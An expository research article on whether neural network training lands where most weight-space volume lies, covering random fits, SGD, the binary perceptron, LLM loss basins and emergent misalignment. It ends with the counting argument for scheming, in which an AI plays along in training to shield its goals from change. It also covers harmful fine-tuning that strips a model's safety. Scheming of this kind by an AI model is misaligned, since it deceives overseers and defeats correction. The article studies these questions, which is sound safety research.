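Here $d$ is the depth, the size $k$ of the inner matrices is the width, and $\sigma$ is an activation function that the network applies to every entry. A guess generalises well if it would also give the right results for the measurements that nobody took.

In the first theorem the depth stays fixed while the width grows. The activation must be antisymmetric, meaning that $\sigma(-a) = -\sigma(a)$, as with tanh or with no activation at all. The weights must be independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, scaled so that outputs keep their size as the network gets wider. Then the probability that Guess and Check finds a good solution approaches the probability that a single random draw is good when nobody checks it against the data:

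$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{fits}) - \Pr(\text{good}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty$$

With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. This is because the entries of $W$ in a very wide network behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so the measured part can't be used to predict the rest. By contrast, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent on two layers without an activation will find a good solution with high probability if it starts from very small weights and the measurements are suitable. Alexander and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Guess and Check can be worse than gradient descent.

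In the second theorem the width stays fixed while the depth grows, and the result is reversed. The probability that Guess and Check fails to find a good solution is at most proportional to $1/d$, so it eventually becomes perfect. This theorem needs stronger assumptions. There is no activation, the true matrix has rank one and size one, and the prior is Gaussian but rescaled so that the product of the weight matrices also has size one. The measurements must have a restricted isometry property, which means that for some $\delta$ below 1 and every matrix $M$ of rank at most two,

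$$(1-\delta)\,\|M\|^2 \le \|\mathcal{A}(M)\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|M\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{A}(M)$ is the list of measurements of $M$ and the bars denote size, the square root of the sum of squares.

The proof works because a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound until one direction dominates. Almost every draw from the prior is therefore close to the right kind of matrix, even without the data. The measurements then determine which one is correct. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, so by the left-hand inequality, two such matrices with nearly the same measurements must be nearly the same matrix.

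Alexander and colleagues also ran experiments with $5 \times 5$ matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. Guess and Check got worse as width increased, until it was no better than chance, and improved as depth increased up to ten layers, the most they tested. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with the Leaky ReLU activation, which neither theorem covers.

Neither theorem specifies how wide or deep a network must be, and the two use different priors. The first also fixes in advance how closely a network must fit the data, so it doesn't rule out that, at every width, a strict enough requirement would make Guess and Check work.

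Another reason not to apply the first theorem directly to image classifiers is that its proof uses inputs at right angles to one another, with each column of $W$ holding the network's output for a different input. In a wide random network with an antisymmetric activation, the outputs for perpendicular inputs are unrelated. But two pictures of a 3 overlap a lot, so a random network tends to respond to them similarly, and fitting one gives information about the other. This may be why the typical wide networks of Yang and colleagues were still as good as trained ones.

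### Accurate networks with little volume

Even if typical fits to a small dataset are mediocre, better ones may exist. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, look for them by training on more data. A fully connected network trained on 60 MNIST images classifies about 67.5% of the test images correctly, and the same design trained on all 60,000 gets 97.7%. The second network's weights also fit the 60 images, but training on those 60 alone never produces them.

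They move each network's weights in 500 random directions and record how far the weights can go before the training loss on the 60 images exceeds 0.1. A network is at a "flat" minimum of the loss if its weights can move a long way and at a "sharp" one if they can't. The 97.7% network was at a much sharper minimum, with a far smaller volume around it. The same was true of networks for CIFAR-10 photographs. This contradicts a common rule of thumb that flatter minima generalise better, although Fan and colleagues found that the rule often holds among networks trained on the same data.

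As the dataset grew, nearly all the volumes shrank, but those of the less accurate networks shrank faster. This can change which networks are typical. Suppose, for illustration, that mediocre networks with a 30% error rate fill a volume of $10^{-100}$ and excellent ones with a 2% error rate fill $10^{-110}$, so about one in ten billion randomly drawn fits is excellent. Now add 100 random training examples. On average, $0.7^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, of the mediocre volume still fits, compared with $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, of the excellent volume. The excellent networks now fill about 40,000 times as much volume as the mediocre ones.

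On image tasks, Fan and colleagues found a regular relationship between the amount of training data and how far they could move a trained network's weights. In the fully connected MNIST network, the largest distance was roughly proportional to $D^{-0.18}$, where $D$ is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the distance by about a third, which in a network with 100,000 weights would divide the corresponding volume by about $10^{18{,}000}$.

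Their volumes are only rough estimates, since random directions miss most of the volume in many dimensions. They argue that the differences between networks are larger than these errors. This is plausible for the image tasks, where the ordering was much the same with 50 directions as with 500. The argument is less convincing for modular arithmetic and for the "swiss roll", another spiral-shaped dataset. With enough data on these tasks, the trained networks were sometimes in smaller regions than networks trained on still more data, and these differences in volume were no larger than those between repeated runs.

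Fan and colleagues also measure the region around one network at a time, whereas the volume hypothesis is about the total volume of all good fits. A million small regions can have more total volume than one large region, just as the less probable sequences of a biased coin are together more probable than the single most probable one. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may explain the two exceptions.

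The same distinction may matter for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. In modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues saw the region around a network shrink steadily as its test accuracy rose. But *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an especially strong high-entropy advantage under grokking, meaning that the networks that generalise have more volume in total. Both can be true if the generalising networks sit in many narrow regions, but this is only a guess because the two groups measured volume very differently.

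### What "most" depends on

Typical fits became more accurate with more training data for every network and dataset that Pakman and colleagues tested, in line with the argument from the prior. The evidence on network size is mixed. Chiang and colleagues found that width improves random fits, Peleg and Hein found no benefit, and Alexander and colleagues prove that width can make random fits useless. Pakman and colleagues found the wider network's typical fit to be better in five of six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Depth helped in Zhang's spiral task and in matrix factorisation but hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments. It had mixed effects in the experiments of Pakman and colleagues, who attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets.

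The studies also use different priors. Pakman and colleagues count settings in which each weight is −1 or +1. Yang and colleagues limit the weights to a finite range, because the volumes would otherwise be infinite, and use a narrower range for wider networks. They report that moderate changes to the range made no qualitative difference. Larger changes could make one, since Mingard and colleagues found that sufficiently large random weights make complicated behaviour typical.

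The share of good fits depends on the true rule, even when the data, the network and the prior are fixed. The two training examples for the network with three weights fit both $y = 2x + 1$ and $y = x^2 - x + 3$, but the right answer at $x = 10$ is 21 under the first rule and 93 under the second. With the narrow bell curve as the prior, about 84% of the perfect fits are good if the first rule is true, and practically none are if the second is.

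Pakman and colleagues make a related objection to the volume hypothesis as an explanation. They consider it either tautological or ill-defined as a foundation, because whether a network generalises well depends on more than the training set. They see it as a consequence of simplicity bias, which is well defined without reference to test data. The prior gives simple functions more probability, so when the true rule is simple, functions close to it take up much of the volume that fits the data. This seems right, and the deep matrix networks are the clearest case, because products of many random matrices are nearly of rank one and the matrix to be recovered had rank one. Good fits had a large volume because of that match, and could have had a much smaller one with a different target.

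## Does training end up where most of the volume is?

Guess and Check reaches each region of good fits in proportion to its volume, but nobody trains a large network that way. An optimiser starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, so how often it reaches a region depends on the volume of starting points that lead there. It can therefore reach a smaller region more often than a larger one.

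Suppose a network has a single weight between 0 and 10, and it fits the data perfectly when the weight is between 0 and 1 or between 9 and 9.1. Between these regions, the loss rises to a peak at 2 and then falls steadily. Above 9.1, it rises again. If we draw weights uniformly until one fits, that weight is in the wide region 91% of the time. Gradient descent from a uniformly drawn start ends in the narrow region 80% of the time, because every start above 2 leads there.

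In the earlier three-weight example, however, the two volumes agree exactly. Gradient descent with small steps only moves the weights in directions that change the predictions on the two training examples, so it ends at the point on the line of perfect fits closest to where it started. If the starting weights are $a_0$, $b_0$ and $c_0$, that point has

$$t = \frac{4 + a_0 - 3b_0 + 2c_0}{14}$$

When training starts from independent standard Gaussian weights, $t$ follows a bell curve with mean $2/7$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{14}$, or about 0.27. Drawing weights from the same Gaussian and keeping only the perfect fits gives the same bell curve. Either way, about 2.3% of the results predict within 1 of the right answer at $x = 10$. The two curves match exactly because this network's predictions are linear in its weights, which isn't true of real neural networks.

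### A million training runs

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) directly compares the two probabilities for real networks. For a training set $S$ and a behaviour $f$ that fits it, $P_B(f|S)$ is the probability of $f$ under the posterior that Guess and Check samples. $P_{SGD}(f|S)$ is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at $f$, which measures the size of $f$'s "basin of attraction".

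The main test trained a network with two layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to label 10,000 handwritten digits as even or odd. Two networks counted as behaving the same if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. That leaves $2^{100}$ possible behaviours, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, that all fit the training data.

They trained the network a million times from different random starts, stopping each run once the network got every training example right, and counted how often each behaviour came up. Guess and Check would never finish with 10,000 examples, so they approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process and drew a million samples from that approximation. A Gaussian process exactly describes the outputs of a random network whose layers are infinitely wide.

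The distributions for SGD and the posterior were very similar. The probabilities of the common behaviours typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average behaviour has a probability of only $10^{-30}$. The same few tens of behaviours made up 90% of the probability in both. The average test error was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD.

Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that the network's bias towards accurate behaviours comes mainly from its design, and that the optimiser makes smaller differences. For example, changing the batch size (the number of examples per step) shifted the probabilities, and changing the learning rate could offset this.

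This is the strongest evidence that training samples roughly by volume, but it has limits that matter for safety. The behaviours that both methods found made up 99.96% of the posterior samples but only 97.7% of the SGD runs, so about 2.3% of training runs ended in a behaviour that never appeared in a million draws from the posterior. That discrepancy is small for predicting average accuracy, but it could be large for judging whether a behaviour that is very rare in the posterior is also rare among trained networks.

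The test also can't distinguish networks that agree on the 100 images but behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Using more images would help, but Mingard and colleagues note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed.

They also found that not every kind of gradient descent matches the posterior so well. They tested the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Ten million samples from it missed behaviours that accounted for about a third of SGD's runs. They suspected that the tiny steps were the cause but hadn't confirmed it.

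### The strong form and the basin form

Scherlis and Belrose separate two versions of the claim that training samples by volume. The strong version is that training draws from the posterior exactly, so that the probability density at a weight setting $\theta$ depends only on the starting density $\rho$ and the loss $L$:

$$p(\theta) \propto \rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}$$

They think training probably doesn't end up where most of the volume is for real networks. In principle, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that adds carefully chosen random noise to each training step, does end up there, but only after unrealistically long training.

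Their counterexample for gradient descent is a loss shaped like a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose there are two weights and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\theta_1^2 + 4\theta_2^2\right)$$

Gradient descent with tiny steps shrinks the first weight by a factor of $e^{-t}$ after time $t$ and the second by $e^{-4t}$. If both start with a standard deviation of 1, then at $t = 1$ their standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.018. The points $(0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ have the same loss, 0.02, and almost the same starting density, so they are about equally probable under the posterior. But after training to $t = 1$, the first point is 2.6 million times as probable as the second, because training shrinks the second weight much faster, since the loss is steeper in that direction.

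The noise in SGD could make training end up where most of the volume is if it were equally strong in every direction. In practice, the noise is stronger in steeper directions, so the strong version of the claim still fails.

All of this happens inside a single bowl, so it doesn't affect which bowl training ends up in. The weaker version, which Scherlis and Belrose call the basin volume hypothesis, is about which bowl that will be. Under this hypothesis, the total probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the starting measure of the neighbourhood that contains it. Where training stops within the neighbourhood doesn't matter.

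They also give a formula for how far any training method departs from sampling by volume. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions with low training loss, and let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of starting weights. Then

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} = \ln\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \ln\frac{\bar{f}(A)}{\bar{f}(B)}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average factor by which training has raised the density in a region. Before training, $\bar{f}$ is 1 everywhere and the second term is zero. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that, for suitable regions, the volume term should still be the larger of the two at the end of training.

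In the one-weight example, training usually ends up in the narrow region, even though the wide region has 10 times the volume. The volume term is $\ln 10 = 2.3$ in favor of the wide region. Training raises the density 40 times as much in the narrow region, so the density term is $-\ln 40 = -3.7$. The total is −1.4, which gives odds of 1 to 4 that training ends up in the wide region. In a real network the volume term can be enormous, since local volumes differ by millions of orders of magnitude, but nothing in the formula keeps the density term small in high dimensions.

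The poisoned image classifier generalised badly and had a smaller local volume, as we would expect from the basin hypothesis. But this is limited evidence about where training ends up, because the classifier became poisoned when the experimenters rewarded wrong answers, not because of the relative sizes of the regions training could reach. Scherlis and Belrose say that more research is needed to confirm or refute any specific version of the hypothesis. They propose measuring the volume of the starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would be a direct test.

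They also expect the choice of optimiser to matter. Adaptive methods such as Adam rescale their steps, which partly undoes the parameter-function map's bias towards simple behaviour. This might be why these methods often generalise worse than SGD.

### Almost all solutions, and the ones that algorithms find

The clearest case of training ending up away from most of the volume is the binary perceptron. It is a single artificial neuron with $N$ weights, each −1 or +1, that has to label $M$ random examples correctly. If we reverse the sign of every example whose label is negative, a weight setting $w$ is a solution when

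$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{ji}\,w_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every example } j = 1, \ldots, M$$

The difficulty of fitting random examples depends on $\alpha = M/N$, the ratio of examples to weights. According to *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024), solutions typically exist up to a ratio of about 0.83, so a neuron with 10,000 weights can fit about 8,300 random examples. Each of the $2^N$ weight settings gets each example right with probability one half, so the expected number of settings that fit all $M$ examples is $2^{N-M}$. With 10,000 weights and 5,000 examples, that is $2^{5000}$.

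Despite these numbers, almost every solution is isolated. Getting from a typical solution to any other requires flipping at least some fixed fraction of the weights. Physicists conjectured this decades ago and call it strong freezing.

A rough calculation shows why it happens. Flipping one of $N$ weights in a typical solution breaks a given example with probability of about $0.64/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 weights and 5,000 examples, all the examples survive a flip with probability

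$$(1 - 0.0064)^{5000} \approx 10^{-14}$$

There are only 10,000 weights to flip, so there is almost certainly no other solution one flip away. Flipping more weights at once gives more combinations to try but also makes the network get more examples wrong. In a large enough network, the second effect outweighs the first until the number of flips reaches a small fixed fraction of all the weights.

Mathematicians first proved strong freezing for a symmetric version of the problem, in which every sum has to be close to zero instead of positive. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) extends the proof to a broad class of perceptrons that includes the original. With high probability, the share of solutions that have another solution nearby is at most $e^{-c\sqrt{N}}$ for some constant $c$. If $c$ were 1, the bound for 10,000 weights would be about one in $10^{43}$.

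Many efficient algorithms find solutions to the binary perceptron when the ratio is low enough, even though its solutions are expected to be isolated at every ratio above zero. This is surprising because nothing near an isolated solution indicates that it is close, so an algorithm that improves its weights step by step seems to have no way to find one. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) points out that the binary perceptron is a striking exception to an influential conjecture about related problems, that efficient algorithms stop working once the solutions break up into separate clusters.

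The algorithms succeed by finding atypical solutions. Physicists who examined these solutions found each one surrounded by a dense region of others, as *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) recounts. *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) found signs of such regions in the symmetric model, using a method from physics that isn't fully rigorous. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, then proved that in both models, at low ratios, a connected cluster of solutions spans almost the whole space, although it contains a vanishing share of all solutions. They also proved that an efficient algorithm finds a member of this cluster with high probability.

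That left open whether a different algorithm could find the typical solutions. The 2026 results rule this out for important classes of algorithm. One is stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the examples change slightly. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) covers algorithms that have to commit to choices as the data arrive. These results don't cover every efficient algorithm, and it is still unknown whether algorithms stop working at exactly the ratio where the rare clusters disappear.

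So a statement can be true of almost all solutions and false of every solution that a practical algorithm finds. If the isolated weight settings were dangerous and the clustered ones benign, almost all solutions would be dangerous, but these algorithms would almost never find a dangerous one. If the clustered ones were dangerous and the isolated ones benign, counting solutions would make training look much safer than it is.

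But the binary perceptron is a very simple network, and its examples are random, so there is no rule for it to learn. Its weights also can't change gradually, whereas networks with continuous weights often have flat directions, along which the weights can change with little effect on the loss.

Something similar does happen in slightly larger networks. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, describe earlier work on shallow networks in which simple algorithms can reach wide, flat minima that coexist with exponentially more numerous minima of other kinds. They measure flatness by local entropy. For a weight setting $w$, this is

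$$\Phi(w, d) = \frac{1}{N}\ln(\text{share of settings near } w \text{ that fit at least as well})$$

where $d$ sets how far away "near" extends. With 10,000 weights, a local entropy of −0.01 means that a share of $e^{-100}$ of the nearby settings fit as well as $w$ does. Values closer to zero mean a flatter region.

Pittorino and colleagues trained standard image classifiers with two methods designed to find regions of high local entropy. One method trains several copies of the network at once and pulls them towards their average, which works best in regions wide enough for all the copies to have low loss. Both methods found flatter minima and improved accuracy on new images. The usual loss functions and ReLU neurons already push shallow networks towards such regions, so the loss may explain part of what appears to be the optimiser's own tendency to find them.

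### Random directions around a language model

When developers add a new skill or a safety measure to a large language model, they almost always start from a pretrained model rather than from random weights. The pretrained model has already learned from a huge amount of text, and they fine-tune it on a smaller dataset. Where training ends up then depends on the region around the pretrained weights and how fine-tuning moves through it.

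In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took three models with seven or eight billion parameters and moved their weights in different directions. At each distance, they tested the model's general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests.

They found wide basins in random directions. The scores stayed nearly constant up to some distance and then collapsed, and different random directions gave almost identical results. They report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Larger models had wider basins.

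They then used an optimiser to search for the worst direction, keeping the move the same total length as the random noise. There was no basin in that direction, and every ability had collapsed at the smallest distance they tried.

The two results are compatible because of how little a random direction has in common with any particular one. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights becomes unsafe once it has moved more than 0.1 in one specific direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight moves the model a total distance of

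$$0.01 \times \sqrt{7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 837$$

but its movement in the dangerous direction is typically only about 0.01. The chance that it goes past 0.1 is below $10^{-23}$, so even a billion random tests would almost certainly miss the problem. An optimiser that heads straight for it needs to travel only 0.1, less than one eight-thousandth as far as the noise.

Testing a claim such as "over 90% of directions are safe" takes few samples, whatever the number of weights. If 44 random directions all turn out to be safe, the claim holds with 99% confidence, because $0.9^{44}$ is just under 0.01. But fine-tuning follows the gradient of a loss, which depends on the data, so its direction isn't random.

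Chen and colleagues tested this with three kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. They first examined the direction from the model to an official later version, trained on similar data. Safety stayed intact across the basin, much as it did in a random direction. The basin was narrower and sharper along the direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that differs more from the original training data.

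For the third test, they trained the model for just 10 steps on harmful requests with compliant answers. Its safety collapsed quickly, while its other abilities stayed intact. They describe such fine-tuning as moving in nearly the worst direction, but the worst direction they found destroyed the model's other abilities along with its safety. The harmful training seems to have been more selective, which may be more worrying, because a model that still works is more useful to an attacker.

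They also quote earlier figures showing how little data this can take. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 10 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. In a separate test, one pass through the Alpaca dataset, which wasn't designed to do harm, raised the same model's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Could a wide enough basin guarantee safety in every direction? Chen and colleagues derive a bound of this kind. Suppose a model with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in its weights has an average safety score of $p$. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $\Delta$ in any direction, the average score of the new model, with the same noise, is at least

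$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For Qwen2.5-7B they establish that $p$ is at least 0.9 when $\sigma = 0.003$. The guaranteed score then falls to 50% when $\Delta$ is only about 0.004. A single training step that changed each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001 would move the model by 0.84, and by then the guarantee is worthless. The noise itself has a length of about 250. A basin that is hundreds of units wide in nearly every direction therefore guarantees safety for a few thousandths of a unit when the direction is unrestricted.

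Wider basins may still protect against accidental damage. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model while adding noise to its weights. This made the model more robust to random changes, and it lost less ability in later fine-tuning. They expect ordinary fine-tuning to do no more harm than random noise of a suitable size. This is reasonable when the new data resemble the old, but the Alpaca results suggest it becomes less so as the two diverge.

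### What else lies near pretrained weights

For some tasks, random changes to a pretrained model do more than leave it intact. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often this made them better at a task. If $s(\theta)$ is the model's score, they define the density of solutions that improve it by at least $m$ as

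$$\delta(m) = \Pr\left[s(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\right]$$

where each component of the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.005. The density rose steadily with model size. In small models, good variants were so rare that finding one required a guided search, whereas large models had many of them close by.

Gan and Isola scored 500 of the variants on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. The variants of larger models differed more from one another.

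They then turned this into a training method that resembles Guess and Check. It makes several thousand random changes to the weights, keeps the 50 variants that do best on the training examples, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. The method mostly matched or beat standard methods that use the same amount of computation but take hundreds of guided steps. Part of the gain comes from voting, which also improves the standard methods. Without pretraining, the method's score stayed near zero at every model size.

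Pretraining therefore changes which volume is relevant. Good language models are extremely rare among random weight settings, but models that are good at a specific task can make up a sizeable share of the weight settings near a pretrained model. In an experiment with a much smaller network, Gan and Isola found that this required varied pretraining. A network that had learned many shapes of curve had useful variants nearby, but when a network had learned only straight lines, the variants near it behaved almost identically.

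Some of the gains come only from better formatting. On a set of school mathematics problems, their method brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7% accuracy. Of the improvement, 19 percentage points came from answers that the original model had got right but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. Formatting may also help explain an apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues, who report that scores hardly change inside a basin. If two tests treat unusual formatting differently, one could show a change in the model that the other doesn't.

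Gan and Isola suggest that variants near a model might also differ in personality, but they did not measure dangerous behaviour. Suppose that 1% of the variants that improve a task also give harmful advice, and that this is unrelated to how well they do the task. Then about 1% of the variants that random search selects will give harmful advice, in proportion to their volume. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to keep to that proportion. If the same change in the weights lowers the training loss and makes the advice harmful, gradient descent will move in that direction no matter how few random changes have both effects.

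### Narrow and general misalignment

Something like this seems to happen in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave in many unrelated situations. A model that misbehaves only on the trained task would fit the training data, but so would one that misbehaves in general, so the data alone can't explain why the general behaviour so often appears.

A small change to the model can produce the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by Turner, Soligo and their colleagues that found it across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning adjusted only a single rank-one adapter, which is a small addition to one of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix.

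Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to produce the narrow behaviour instead. They repeated one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules, hoping some runs would reach a different minimum of the loss. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on unrelated questions while fitting the training data equally well or better.

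This suggests that training reaches the general behaviour more easily, but not that the behaviour fills more volume. All the runs started from the same model, and a handful of schedules covers very little of the space around it. Narrow solutions could be rare, or common in regions these runs never reached.

The starting point does seem to matter. Zhang and colleagues could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned it would be on those questions afterward. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated ones. If the original model already processes two kinds of question similarly, a change that affects its answers to one may carry over to the other.

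Small details of the data can also affect where training ends up, even details like response length that have nothing to do with whether an answer is harmful. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first appeared to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses. When the experimenters evened out the lengths while keeping the content the same, further training could push the models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

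## What does this do to the counting argument for scheming?

The counting argument for scheming goes from "more of the possible AIs are schemers" to "training will probably produce a schemer". The experiments on weights undermine this step, because neither random weights nor training makes all behaviours equally likely. But the experiments don't show that schemers are rare, since a schemer would do well on the accuracy tests they use.

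### The strict argument

In the gold-coin example, Carlsmith compares schemers with three kinds of non-schemer, which want the coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. What he calls the strict counting argument goes like this:

1. To earn high reward, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
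3. So more of the possible high-reward AIs are schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will select a schemer.

The second step holds only if playing along in training helps the AI's goal, for example by protecting it from further changes. If training would change the goal anyway, scheming does little to advance it, whether the goal is paperclips, staples or happiness. This condition works like a shared factor, because it would fail for nearly all the goals at once, however many there are.

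Carlsmith himself doubts the last step. He compares careless counting to claiming that nobody could build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. The strict argument is less careless, since it only counts AIs that earn high reward. But getting from the third step to the fourth requires assuming that training is equally likely to select each of these AIs, and training can favor some models over others with equal scores. In epoch-wise double descent, for example, a network reaches zero training error while its test error is still high, and further training lowers the test error even though the training error stays at zero.

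One could instead treat the AIs as equally likely because we don't know which ones training is more likely to produce. Carlsmith answers with an analogy. Suppose Bob is choosing a restaurant in a city with 100 Chinese restaurants, 10 Mexican ones and 1 Thai one. If every restaurant is equally likely, Bob has a 90% chance of eating Chinese food. But if he mostly chooses by cuisine and we don't know his favourite, the chance is closer to a third.

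Even an enormous ratio might not matter much. Carlsmith imagines an invented ratio of $2^{100}$ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can cut the remaining goals by at least half. Overcoming the ratio would then take 100 extra steps, while a very large training run might have more than a million. However, a step only reduces the ratio if it favours non-schemers over schemers, which can't happen on examples where both behave identically. Carlsmith hopes that schemers' extra reasoning puts them at some disadvantage, so that training would favour non-schemers.

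### The hazy argument

Carlsmith is moved by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, assuming that scheming works. So without a strong explanation of why training won't select a schemer, the possibility should get substantial weight.

The number of goals still matters here, but only because it makes scheming a more plausible option. Carlsmith says he wouldn't argue the same way about an AI that aims for high reward because it wants the lab's staff to get raises. That is a single peculiar goal, while many different goals could lead to scheming. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal" and admits that he may give it weight partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

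Suppose somebody thinks the strict argument, if sound, would make a schemer 99.9% likely, and that otherwise each of the four kinds of AI is equally likely. If they give the strict argument a 50% chance of being sound, their probability of a schemer is 62%. At 10% it is about 32%, and at zero it is still 25%. So most of the probability can come from treating schemers as one of four equally likely options. The 25% would become 50% with only two options, schemer and non-schemer, and 10% if we divided the non-schemers into nine kinds.

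In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, Carlsmith frames the worry as a question about the burden of proof. He supposes that advanced AIs have goals and understand their situation, that many goals lead to scheming, and that schemers do nearly as well as possible in training, and he asks what grounds we would then have for assuming that training has produced a non-schemer. The question is fair, but anyone who assumes that training has produced a schemer also needs grounds.

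### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope's main objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary networks. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits (does well on the training data but badly on new data) can do almost anything on new inputs. More of the networks that fit the training data therefore overfit, so by the counting argument, training should produce a network that overfits.

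Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ possible functions. After training on 992 examples, about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of these still fit perfectly. Belrose and Pope say that the share with more than 50% accuracy on the other pairs is too small for standard software to compute. Sanov's theorem gives an estimate. A random function gets each new sum right with probability 1/19,999, and the probability that it gets at least half of them right is around

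$$10^{-185{,}000{,}000}$$

Yet trained networks do generalise on this task. Belrose and Pope add that if the argument were right, wider networks should do worse, because they can represent more functions. In practice, wider networks usually do better when the starting weights and learning rate are scaled to suit the width.

The count includes networks that fit their training data but fail on new data, and such networks do exist. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding a network for failing on held-out data. These networks had almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. Many were close in parameter space to the path of an ordinary training run, which ended at 98.5% test accuracy. So training usually doesn't end at one of these networks, even though it passes near them.

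This is a strong objection to step four of the strict argument. It shows that even if one kind of function outnumbers another by a margin with 185 million digits, the count may be no evidence of which function training will find.

### What should be counted?

Hubinger replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the parody is based on counting the wrong things. He gives a small version of it about data points that lie on a line. There is supposedly only one way to implement a line, but a network that memorises the points can do anything elsewhere, so it should be more likely to memorise. Hubinger says there are a huge number of ways to implement a line, because one can take the shortest program that draws it and add comments or other unused code.

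Another commenter gives a numerical example. Suppose a network has one megabyte of memory, which is 8 million bits, and a table of the training examples takes half of it. That leaves 4 million free bits, so $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ networks contain the table, even if every free bit changes what the network does on new inputs. A rule that takes one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 free bits. So $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$ times as many networks follow the rule as contain the table, although those that follow the rule all compute the same function.

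The parameter-function map explains how generalising networks can be a tiny minority of functions but a large majority of weight settings. Hubinger says that he never meant to count functions, so the failure of the parody doesn't affect his argument. He's right that one can reject the parody and keep some other count, but the argument then depends on doing that count for schemers, which nobody has done.

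A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post sketches how the count might go. "The goal is" is a shorter piece of code than "The goal is helpfulness". If training leaves the place for the goal blank, whatever bits are there become the AI's goal. If helpfulness requires 50 particular bits, blank-goal programs outnumber helpful ones by $2^{50}$ to 1. This assumes that the AI has a separate place for its goal and that nearly any goal in it would lead to the same good behaviour in training. It also leaves out any code that a schemer needs and a helpful AI doesn't. If that code took 60 bits, helpful programs would outnumber schemers by $2^{10}$ to 1. The same commenter replies that a powerful AI would have the necessary skills whatever its goal was, so they shouldn't count against schemers alone. The ratio therefore depends on how much of this code helpful AIs would also have.

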